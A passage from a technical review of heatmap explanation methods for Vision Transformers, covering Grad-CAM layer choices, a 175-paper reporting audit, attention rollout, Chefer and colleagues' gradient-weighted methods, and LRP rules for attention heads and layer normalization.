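| After the first normalization | 197 × 768 | a token before this layer's attention |
| Attention matrices | 12 tables of 197 × 197 | the weights with which a token draws on the others |
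| Outputs of the heads | 12 tables of 197 × 64 | what a token has collected in one head |
| After the second normalization | 197 × 768 | a token after attention, ready for the MLP |
| Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | what the MLP adds to a token |
| Output of the layer | 197 × 768 | a token after both residual connections |

Wall and colleagues remark that features taken from the first place don't yet include relations between patches. This is true within one layer, but the tokens entering layer 12 have already been through attention eleven times.

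The attention matrices don't have channels in the usual sense. A common solution is to keep only the [CLS] row of each matrix, which has one weight per patch, and treat the 12 heads as 12 channels. The result also depends on whether the ReLU comes before or after the sum over heads. If two heads give a patch the values 3 and −2, summing first gives 1, while applying the ReLU first gives 3.

Reshaping is simple, but the code has to match the model's grid size and number of extra tokens. The tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* gives a function for a model with 145 tokens. The function drops the first token and arranges the other 144 in a 12 by 12 grid. It would fail on ViT-B/16, which has 196 patches. DeiT, another Vision Transformer, has a distillation token as well as [CLS], so removing only [CLS] would leave one token too many for the grid.

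With 12 layers, six places and two weightings, there are $12 \times 6 \times 2 = 144$ possible maps for one image and one class. Wall and colleagues also show the raw attention from [CLS] to the patches, averaged over the heads, for each layer, which adds 12 maps and brings the total to 156. The choice of applying the ReLU before or after combining the heads would add another 48.

They computed these maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the object. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. One photograph can't show which version is best, but the differences show that "we used Grad-CAM" doesn't specify which heatmap was computed. Researchers could also pick the most convincing of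 the 156, perhaps without meaning to mislead, and readers couldn't tell.

### Why patch gradients vanish at the end

Some of the 144 maps are blank because the gradient of the class score with respect to their patch tokens is exactly zero. The tokens exchange information for the last time in the attention step of layer 12. After that, the network processes each token separately and computes the class scores from [CLS] alone, so changing a patch token at this stage has no effect on the scores.

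In layer 12, this applies to the outputs of the heads, the tokens after the second normalization, the output of the MLP and the output of the layer. With the patch average, all the column weights at these four places are zero. The map is therefore zero too, and rescaling it would divide zero by zero. In the attention matrices of layer 12, only the [CLS] row has a nonzero gradient.

The first normalization in layer 12 comes before the last self-attention step, where its patch tokens supply the keys and values that [CLS] uses, so their gradients generally aren't zero. The MMClassification software library's documentation page, *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, warns against using the output of the last attention block. Its example for a Vision Transformer is `backbone.layers.11.ln1`, the first normalization in layer 12, because the code counts from zero.

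The same problem can affect published formulas. Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, take the output of the MLP in the last layer of ViT-B/16 and average the gradients over the patches. This works if the classifier uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them, but if it used only [CLS], every weight in their formula would be zero. Readers therefore need to know how a model computes the class score from its tokens to interpret such a map.

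Taking the gradient at [CLS] avoids a blank map, but at the output of layer 12, the method applies weights from [CLS] to patch tokens that have no influence on the score. Replacing all 196 patch tokens with random numbers at that point would completely change the heatmap without changing the class score.

Such a map may still show where the object is. Karjauv took a ViT-B/16 trained to classify from [CLS] and applied its classifier to each final patch token. The classifier gave the right class in 72.7% of the grid cells that overlapped a hand-drawn box around the object. This fits the premise of *Adversarial Normalization* (Choi, 2023) that the final patch tokens keep information about their own locations that can help predict the class. Cheng et al. (2025), who propose the GradToken method, stress instead that the last layer's other tokens are not trained when the classifier uses only [CLS].

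Both can be right. Although training doesn't push the final patch tokens towards the correct class, they pass through the same weights as [CLS], and residual connections carry over their content from earlier layers. A map made from them can therefore show where the dog is without showing what the classifier used at that stage.

### Does a token still represent its patch?

Even where the gradients are useful, a heatmap relies on each token representing its own square of the image. Attention weakens this correspondence by moving information between patches. Karjauv measured the effect on ImageNet photographs by applying the classifier to every cell of the final grid, before and after covering the object. The table shows the percentage of images in which at least one cell outside the object's box was assigned the object's class.

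| Network | Type | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Swin | transformer | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | convolution and attention | 90.3 | 37.9 |
| ViT-B/16, using [CLS] | transformer | 86.2 | 24.4 |

In the transformers, background tokens often carried evidence for the class, and this evidence disappeared when the object was removed. A heatmap can therefore highlight a patch of grass because the dog's features have reached that token, even if the grass itself isn't evidence for "dog".

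The contrast with convolutional networks is less clear than it appears from the averages. ResNet-18 fell by 46 points, not much less than Swin's 53, because a cell in a deep convolutional layer also depends on a wide area. Covering the object creates an unnatural image. ViT-B/16 also has 196 cells, while the other networks have 49, so it has more chances to produce at least one match.

A second experiment supports the idea that patch tokens hold information from elsewhere in the image. Karjauv trained small networks with a three-layer classifier on the averaged features, instead of the usual single layer. The class score then no longer divides exactly among the patches, but he could still apply the classifier to one cell at a time. In ResNet-18, it gave the right class for 16.3% of object cells, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary linear classifier. In a small Vision Transformer, the figures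 were 47.4% and 49.7%. He suggests that attention had already given each patch token much of the context that the larger classifier needed.

Some patch tokens may hardly represent their patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) describes background tokens whose vectors have much larger norms than those of other tokens. Karjauv cites the paper for the finding that extra tokens, called "registers", can absorb non-semantic information that patch tokens would otherwise carry. Without registers, the token for a patch of empty sky can store information unrelated to the sky.

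Grad-CAM multiplies weights by activations, so a long token vector can produce a bright spot in an empty part of the picture. The risk is greatest at the output of a layer, where the tokens keep their full lengths. Layer normalization removes most of the difference in length, which is another reason to prefer the normalized tokens. But it can't restore the link between a token and its patch if the token's content came from elsewhere.

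### What the 175 papers did

Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and Vision Transformers. They kept papers available from the open-access collection of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal *IEEE Access*. This left about 550 candidates, which they screened by hand for papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a Vision Transformer. They added earlier works that those papers relied on for a transformer-specific version. They read all 175 papers in the final set and recorded what each cited for its method.

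| Basis for using Grad-CAM on a Vision Transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own justification, or a transformer-specific source that it follows | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer-specific source, without saying that it follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 | 10% |
| No source for Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

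Readers can't tell from a citation of the original Grad-CAM paper which of the six places was used, because those places don't exist in a convolutional network. Citing pytorch-grad-cam helps only a little, since users of that library choose the layer themselves. The 101 papers counted are those without a transformer-specific source. Some of their heatmaps may still be reproducible, because a paper can cite only the original method and still name the layer it used.

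The 26 papers with a better basis contain 13 distinct versions of the method. The other 13 papers reuse one of four of these: eight follow the image-text model ALBEF, three follow Chefer and colleagues, and two other versions have one follower each. Six of the 13 versions use token features and seven use attention. They differ in more than small details:

- Chefer and colleagues needed Grad-CAM as a baseline for their own relevance method. Because the patch gradients at the final output are zero, they used the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer, which they described as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM.
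- CLIP-ES, a segmentation method built on CLIP, takes the tokens after the first normalization of the last layer. It backpropagates from the probability after the softmax, so the weights also depend on competing classes.
- A classifier for lung nodules averages the gradients over the columns instead of the patches, which gives one weight per token. Its printed formula then adds up the weighted tokens, leaving one number per column and none for the individual patches. The paper doesn't explain in detail how it turns this result into a picture.

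Five of the 13 versions don't specify exactly where in the layer the features come from, so researchers who follow one of these sources faithfully may still have to guess part of the method. Chefer and colleagues' baseline is only one version of Grad-CAM. Other versions might do better or worse, so a new method that beats this baseline may not beat them all.

Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmap only as a picture. Another 17 used it for measurements, and 23 used it within a larger system, for example to choose patches to mask or to produce a first outline for segmentation. A missing detail matters more in those 23 papers, because the heatmap affects the system's output as well as its explanation.

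The audit's three sources leave out nearly all medical journals, where Grad-CAM is especially common, and its count for 2026 stops in April. Wall and colleagues defined both terms broadly, including Score-CAM and LayerCAM among the methods and Swin among the Vision Transformers, but they excluded papers that used only the original CAM. They had to infer some methods from incomplete descriptions, and they recorded what the papers reported without checking the code.

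These limits make the exact percentages uncertain for the whole field. The main finding is more secure, because much of the sample came from major conferences and there is no obvious reason their papers would describe methods less carefully than others. The audit didn't test whether any heatmap was faithful, and a fully described method can still produce a misleading map.

### Models designed to produce a map

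Some researchers change the transformer to give it a clearer source for a heatmap, because an ordinary model has only one [CLS] token. That token's attention to the patches is the same whichever class we ask about, so the raw attention map for a photograph of a cat and a dog can't separate the two animals.

Eshghi and colleagues classify several solutions as token-level methods. TS-CAM combines the attention between the class token and the patches with class-specific values computed from the patch tokens. The attention indicates which patches the class token drew on, and the values distinguish the classes. MCTformer replaces the single class token with one for each class, so each class has its own row in the attention matrix, which can serve as its map. Prompt-CAM learns extra tokens, called prompts, that stand for classes, and displays the attention from a class's prompt to the patches.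 It is meant for fine distinctions, such as those between similar species.

These designs leave much less choice of map, since the model provides a particular one for each class. As with CAM on VGGnet, however, the map explains only the modified model. Eshghi and colleagues also note that it is still difficult to keep the maps specific to one class, control the background, and match tokens to pixels. A separate class token solves only the first of these problems, because the patch tokens still mix with one another.

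### Maps for words in ALBEF

Users of image-text models may also want to know which part of an image matches a word. In the audit, 54 of the 175 papers applied Grad-CAM to such models. The most widely followed version comes from ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021). Selvaraju was also first author on the Grad-CAM paper.

ALBEF has one encoder for the image, one for the text and a third that combines their outputs through cross-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from the words, and the keys and values come from the image patches. The attention matrix therefore has one row per text token and one column per image token. The row for "dog" contains that word's attention weights for each part of the image.

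The target is usually the image-text matching score, which measures how well the sentence fits the picture. ALBEF backpropagates from this score to the cross-attention matrices in the third layer of the combined encoder. It uses the gradients to weight the attention and averages the results over all the heads and words, which leaves one value per patch. Wall and colleagues give the formula for a closely related method, Plug-and-Play VQA, which answers questions about images:

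$$r_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j}\sum_{h}\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ji}}\Big)A^{(h)}_{ji}.$$

Here $s$ is the score for the match between image and text, $H$ is the number of heads, and $A^{(h)}_{ji}$ is the attention weight from word $j$ to patch $i$ in head $h$. The formula multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient if the gradient is positive and drops the weight otherwise. This is LayerCAM's formula with attention weights in place of activations, so it avoids the averaging problem, although ALBEF and its followers call this kind of map Grad-CAM.

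ALBEF can also produce a map without cross-attention, using the similarity between the separate image and text representations as the target and taking the [CLS] token's attention from the last layer of the image encoder. The ALBEF paper reports that maps from the combined encoder locate things more finely. CLIP compares separate image and text representations and has no combined encoder, so its features have to come from the image side.

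Averaging over the words can hide a patch's high value for one of them. For the caption "A dog on a white bed", a patch with a value of 0.6 for "dog" and 0 for the other five words would have an average of 0.1. Wall and colleagues used BLIP, another model with cross-attention, to compute a separate map for each word of this caption. The maps varied with both the word and the layer, and intermediate layers generally gave the most localized ones.

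In later layers, the maps for individual words became diffuse or disappeared. BLIP computes the matching score from the text's [CLS] token, so the gradients for the other words approach zero near the end of the network, as they do for the image patches in ViT-B/16. One remedy is to compute each head's weight from the gradients at the text's [CLS] token and apply it to the chosen word's attention. This restores a visible map, but the gradients no longer measure how that word affected the score.

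A cross-attention map for "dog" supports a narrower claim than a class heatmap. At best, it shows which patches helped the sentence match the image through that word in one layer. The map can't be taken from activations after the attention step, because each row there belongs to a word and there is no patch grid to display.

### What a paper has to report

To reproduce a heatmap from a Vision Transformer, a reader needs the following:

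- **The model and how it computes the class score**, either from [CLS] or from averaged patch tokens, including any normalization after averaging.
- **The source of the features**, meaning both the layer and the place within it.
- **The target**, such as the predicted class's score before the softmax or an image-text matching score.
- **The weights**, including whether the gradients come from the patches or [CLS], and how the method combines channels and heads.
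- **The path back to the image**, including which extra tokens the method removes, the size of the grid and the way it enlarges and rescales the map.
- **The words**, for an image-text model, and whether the map shows one word or an average.

An author could report most of this in two sentences: "We applied Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16 at the output of the first layer normalization in layer 12, using the predicted class's score before the softmax and averaging the gradients over the 196 patch tokens. We removed [CLS], applied a ReLU, arranged the values in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged it by bilinear interpolation."

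Wall and colleagues accept a citation in place of these details if the cited work specifies them and authors explain any changes they made. It would also help if authors said how they chose the layer. Maps are better evidence if the layer was fixed in advance for all images than if it was chosen after looking at the maps.

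## How were gradients, relevance and attention combined in one map?

A Vision Transformer computes attention weights for every image, so the easiest heatmap to make displays those weights. The usual version, called raw attention, averages the heads of the last layer and shows the [CLS] row, which has one weight per patch. But by the last layer, each token contains information from other patches, so a large weight on the top-left token doesn't necessarily mean that [CLS] uses information from the top left of the image.

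Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this problem on text in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Then they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Across 2000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights of [CLS] averaged 0.69 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last.

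### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a network with 12 layers,

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(12)}\hat A^{(11)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

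The identity represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its old content. Halving makes every row add up to 1. Some later papers leave out the halving, which changes only the scale of the map.

Take a made-up network with two layers and two tokens, [CLS] and a single patch, in that order:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

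Adding the identity and halving gives the two matrices on the left, and their product is the rollout:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.52 & 0.48 \\ 0.24 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The [CLS] row gives the patch a weight of 0.48, which is the sum over two paths. The patch's content can enter [CLS] in layer 1 and stay there ($0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$), or it can stay in the patch token during layer 1 and enter [CLS] in layer 2 ($0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$). Raw attention from the last layer would give the patch a weight of 0.8.

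On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement nearly disappeared on a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow. It is much slower than rollout, and few people use it for images.

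Like raw attention, rollout gives the same map for every class, because its formula doesn't use the class score. This matters most when an image contains objects from several classes. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) measured the gap between removing the lowest-ranked patches first and removing the highest-ranked first, where a wider gap is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and a version of LRP scored 0.34. On Pascal VOC images with two classes, rollout scored 0.15 and LRP scored 0.40.

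Rollout also ignores the values, the vectors that attention averages. If the patch in the example had a value vector of zero in both layers, none of its content would reach [CLS], but its rollout weight would still be 0.48. Rollout leaves out the MLPs too, although they can amplify or erase what attention has delivered. Because no weight is negative, rollout can't distinguish evidence against a class from evidence for it.

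*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout on the grounds that it closely follows the network's own routing, since attention governs how information travels from the patches to [CLS]. Attention does govern this, but the route doesn't show what information travelled along it or how that information affected the score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) carefully limits the term "information flow" to the flow that rollout itself defines, which can differ from what happens to the tokens.

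### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who work on text had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) claimed they do not, because in their models the weights were often inconsistent with gradients, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the parameters that compute them, and that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation.

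In the same year, Serrano and Smith removed words and checked whether the prediction flipped. They found that attention combined with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021).

### Relevance times gradient, rolled out

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined all three ideas. For ViT-B/16 and a chosen class, their method works as follows:

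| Step | What the method does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes it back through the network to every attention matrix | LRP |
| 2 | Computes the gradient of the class score for every attention weight and multiplies it by that weight's relevance | resembles Grad-CAM |
| 3 | Sets negative products to zero and averages over the 12 heads | resembles Grad-CAM |
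| 4 | Adds the identity to each layer's matrix | rollout |
| 5 | Multiplies the 12 matrices | rollout |
| 6 | Takes the [CLS] row, drops its first entry, arranges the other 196 in a grid and enlarges it | rollout |

In symbols, with $R^{(l,h)}$ for the relevance of the attention matrix in layer $l$ and head $h$, and $\odot$ for multiplying entry by entry,

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(l,h)}} \odot R^{(l,h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A^{(12)}\bar A^{(11)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}.$$

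The plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The first step uses only non-negative contributions in the linear layers and rescales relevance at residual connections and matrix products so that the total stays at 1. The second step is closer to LayerCAM than to Grad-CAM because each attention weight keeps its own gradient.

The gradient makes the map depend on the class. Suppose that in one head, [CLS] attends to a cat patch and a dog patch. The relevance values below are the same for both classes because the older LRP variants that Chefer and colleagues tested hardly distinguished between classes.

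| Target | Patch | Attention | Relevance | Gradient | Product | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | cat | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "cat" | dog | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| "dog" | cat | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "dog" | dog | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Attention and relevance are both higher for the dog patch than for the cat patch, whichever class we are explaining. Multiplying them by the gradient leaves only the cat patch for "cat" and only the dog patch for "dog".

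### The tests on ViT

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a pretrained ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a deletion test, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the network's accuracy. They then repeated the test with the lowest-ranked pixels masked first, where a larger area under the curve is better. They also thresholded the heatmaps and compared them with hand-drawn object outlines on 4276 ImageNet images. All values are percentages, and the first two columns use heatmaps for the predicted class.

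| Method | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |

The new method came first in every column, but its lead over rollout is only 3 points in one masking test and 1 point in the other. Rollout does well here partly because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that ignores the class loses little. When Chefer and colleagues computed their heatmaps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, their two masking results improved to 16.04 and 55.04, but rollout can't improve this way because its map is the same for every class.

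The bottom two rows each test one version of Grad-CAM or LRP, so their results may not hold for the methods in general. The Grad-CAM baseline uses the last layer's attention, and Wall and colleagues point out that many versions share the name. The LRP baseline applies the positive-only rule down to the pixels, without the changes that Chefer and colleagues made for transformers. Even in convolutional networks, this rule produces maps that aren't specific to a class, and here its results for the predicted and the correct class were almost identical. Partial LRP comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019). They wanted to know which attention heads matter, so they stopped the propagation at the heads. Chefer and colleagues displayed the relevance of the last attention matrix as a map, and it did far better than relevance propagated all the way to the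 pixels.

They also tested their method with parts removed. Using only the last layer, which involves no multiplication across layers, the three results were 18.01, 52.43 and 59.93. Using attention instead of the gradient, they were 18.23, 52.88 and 59.88. Each part therefore improves the results by one or two points, and the last layer alone provides most of the performance.

The algebra suggests why the rollout step might matter so little. Writing $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the weighted matrices of two layers before the identity is added,

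$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2B_1.$$

If the entries of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are well below 1, the last term is tiny and the map is close to a plain sum over the layers. The paths that run through several patches, which rollout was designed to trace, then contribute little to the map.

### Leaving out the relevance

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced relevance with the attention weights themselves. Each layer's matrix becomes

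$$\bar A = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(h)}} \odot A^{(h)}\right)^{+},$$

and the method updates a running table $R$, which starts as the identity, by $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$. This is the same as multiplying by $I + \bar A$, so for a plain Vision Transformer nothing else has changed. In the example with two animals, the remaining values are 0.8 for the cat patch under "cat" and 1 for the dog patch under "dog".

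This simpler product makes up for some of what rollout ignores. In one head, token $i$ receives $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. By the chain rule,

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot\big(A_{ij}v_j\big).$$

The bracketed term is exactly what token $j$ contributes to token $i$, and the gradient estimates how much that contribution raises the class score. A patch whose value vector is zero now gets zero attribution. The gradient also passes back through all the later layers, so it reflects their MLPs.

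#### Cross-attention

The second method also covers models in which words attend to image regions. It keeps four matrices, for the influence of words on words, regions on regions, regions on words, and words on regions. The first two start as identity matrices. The last two start as zeros because no information has yet passed between the words and the image.

In a layer where words attend to regions, the method uses the tables that track what words have absorbed from other words and what regions have absorbed from other regions. It first rescales the absorbed part of each row in these tables to add up to 1, so that it counts as much as the token's original content. It then multiplies the layer's weighted attention by both tables and adds the product to the regions-on-words table. The final heatmap is the row for the token that gives the answer.

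Chefer and colleagues tried this on LXMERT, which answers questions about images, and on DETR, an object detector. For LXMERT, they removed image regions and measured the model's accuracy. For DETR, they turned each detected object's heatmap into a mask and measured its average precision against a hand-drawn mask.

| Test | Rollout | Grad-CAM | With relevance (2020) | Without relevance (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
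| ViT, highest-ranked first (lower is better) | 20.05 | 34.06 | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| ViT, lowest-ranked first (higher is better) | 53.10 | 41.52 | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| LXMERT, highest-ranked first (lower is better) | 57.23 | 59.21 | 52.75 | 51.10 |
| DETR masks (higher is better) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 |

On ViT the two methods perform almost equally. The large gain on DETR comes from the new rules for cross-attention, since the 2020 method had none and used only the last cross-attention matrix. Even 13.1 is a low score, and it depends on a lenient overlap threshold of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5.

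### Does this make LRP unnecessary?

Chefer and colleagues concluded that the new method doesn't need relevance, at least for this purpose. When they added relevance back on LXMERT, the result stayed at 51.10 for removing the highest-ranked regions and fell slightly, from 63.24 to 62.41, for removing the lowest-ranked. Since LRP is also harder to program, they advise leaving it out.

The advice is sound for anyone using this method. It also fits the earlier finding that the basic LRP rule is often equivalent to gradient times input, because multiplying an attention weight by its gradient is the same calculation. The 2020 rules differed from the basic rule, but the maps ranked the pixels about equally well.

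The result doesn't settle whether a complete LRP heatmap would be better. In the 2020 method, relevance is only one factor in a product, and the finished map no longer divides the class score among the parts of the input. The method's LRP rules may also have been poor. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) left them out of its comparison because they were numerically unstable in preliminary experiments. On ViT-B/16, it measured the gap between the results of removing the least relevant parts first and removing the most relevant parts first, where a larger gap is better. Rollout scored 1.31, the 2021 method 2.60 and the paper's own LRP rules for attention 6.19. Two of the paper's seven authors helped invent LRP, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the difference in scores is too large to call relevance redundant in general.

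Other methods still multiply matrices across layers but weight the attention heads differently. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps LRP but passes relevance only through the heads it identifies as important. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads within a rollout. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the multiplication across layers as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification.

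### What the combined maps leave out

Achtibat and colleagues object that the 2021 method can't show evidence against a class, because it sets every negative product to zero. In the example, the dog patch lowered the "cat" score, but the map leaves it blank, like a patch that had no effect. Keeping the negative values wouldn't easily fix this, because multiplying across layers would turn two negatives into a positive.

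They also object that multiplying relevance by the gradient, as the 2020 method does, approximates a squared relevance, which no longer measures a share of the score. Under the basic rule, relevance already contains the gradient as a factor, so multiplying by the gradient again squares that factor. Evidence against the class would then become positive and remain after the third step. The 2020 method uses different rules, so this describes a tendency rather than an exact result.

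Another objection to rollout and its descendants is their low resolution. They give one value per patch, which Achtibat and colleagues show can leave a checkerboard pattern on the heatmap. Grad-CAM's maps are usually no finer, so only LRP has an advantage over rollout in this respect.

The last objection is that these methods give no relevance to neurons outside the attention matrices. In the 2021 method, unlike in rollout, the MLPs do affect the map through the gradient. But if a single MLP neuron responds to a watermark and raises the score for "horse", the map can at best highlight the watermark. It can't identify the neuron, so a researcher wouldn't know which one to switch off to see whether the prediction changes.

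## How is relevance passed back through an attention layer?

LRP can assign relevance to a single MLP neuron, such as one that responds to a watermark, because it passes the class score back through every layer. Most of a Vision Transformer needs nothing new for this. The linear layers can use the basic, epsilon or gamma rule. A residual connection is a sum, so its two terms share the relevance in proportion to their size. The MLP's activation function passes relevance on unchanged, as a ReLU does. But the rules for convolutional networks don't cover three operations:

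- The softmax in an attention head makes every attention weight depend on all the numbers that go in. It also produces positive weights when those numbers are all zero.
- Attention multiplies activations by each other. A convolutional layer multiplies an activation by a learned weight that is the same for every image, so the activation can take all the relevance. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors depend on the image.
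- Layer normalization divides a token's entries by their spread, which depends on the same entries.

### An attention head with two patches

In a made-up head, [CLS] draws on two patches. The numbers that enter the softmax, the attention logits, are the products of [CLS]'s query with the patches' keys. Here they are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and 0, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Each patch has a value of just one number, 4 for the first and 8 for the second, so the head's output is

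$$0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 8 = 3 + 2 = 5.$$

Suppose the class score equals this output, so the head has a relevance of 5 to pass back. The first patch accounts for 3 of it and the second for 2. Each amount must still be divided between an attention weight and a value.

Researchers first met this problem in machine translation. In 2017, Ding and colleagues applied LRP to a translation model with attention and, according to Achtibat and colleagues, used the basic rule for both factors of a product. If we treat the weights as fixed, the rule assigns relevance of 3 and 2 to the values. If we treat the values as fixed, it assigns 3 and 2 to the weights. Doing both assigns a total of 10, although there was only 5 to distribute. In 2019, Voita and colleagues used LRP to compare the attention heads of a translation model. In 2021, they used it to measure how much the source sentence and the words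 already translated each contribute to a prediction. For products, they used the positive-only rule, which also doubles the relevance.

The softmax caused a more serious problem. Ding and colleagues didn't discuss it, but Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding's group gave each logit the relevance of its weight, as Chefer and colleagues did in 2020. In the example, the second weight would pass its relevance to a logit of 0. The next step back divides the relevance by that logit, because the logit is a product of a query and a key. Software adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, so the result is an enormous number instead of an error. The 2021 translation study expanded the softmax around the actual logits and shared the leftover part equally among them, which can also give relevance to a logit of zero.

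Achtibat and colleagues tried both treatments on a question about Mount Everest, using the language model LLaMa 2. The relevances reached about $10^{15}$ in magnitude, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With either of the two methods described next, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in a transformer. In a ReLU network without biases, this method gives the same result as the basic LRP rule.

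In the example, gradient times input assigns 3 to the value 4 and 2 to the value 8, as expected. But the gradient also runs through the attention weights. Raising the first logit moves attention from the value 8 to the value 4, so the output falls at a rate of $0.75 \times (4 - 5) = -0.75$. Multiplying this by the logit gives about −0.82. The query and the keys each receive that full amount, because the logit is a product of the two. The total is about $5 - 0.82 - 0.82 = 3.35$ instead of 5. Ali and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error depends on twice the covariance between the attention logits and the content that the head averages. Depending on that covariance, a head can count for too much or too little in the heatmap.

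Layer normalization is worse. The share of relevance that survives it is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon},$$

where Var is the variance of the entries and $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth is left. A token with just two entries, 3 and −3, makes the reason clear. Its mean is 0 and its spread is 3, so the normalized entries are 1 and −1. They would still be 1 and −1 if the original entries were 4 and −3, or 6 and −6. No small change to the token affects the output, so the gradient is zero and the relevance disappears. For the same reason, Grad-CAM's values add up to zero in a model that normalizes the averaged token.

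Treating the attention weights and the spread as constants while computing the heatmap solves this problem. Attention and normalization are then linear, and the basic rule conserves relevance. In the attention head, the values receive relevances of 3 and 2, and the queries and keys receive none. In the normalization example, a relevance of 1 at the first normalized entry splits into 0.5 for each original entry, because subtracting the mean makes the result depend on both.

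This method became known as CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It is easy to program because the user only has to mark the attention weights and the spread as constants, then compute gradient times input on the modified network. Ali and colleagues report that it runs at least as fast as ordinary gradient times input. They tested it on text, molecules and handwritten digits converted into graphs, but not on Vision Transformers.

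CP-LRP shows what an attention head passed on, but not why the head weighted its inputs as it did. In the example, [CLS] gave little weight to the patch with the larger value, and this low weight affected the output. The weight came from the query and keys, which receive no relevance in CP-LRP.

### AttnLRP: dividing relevance between both factors

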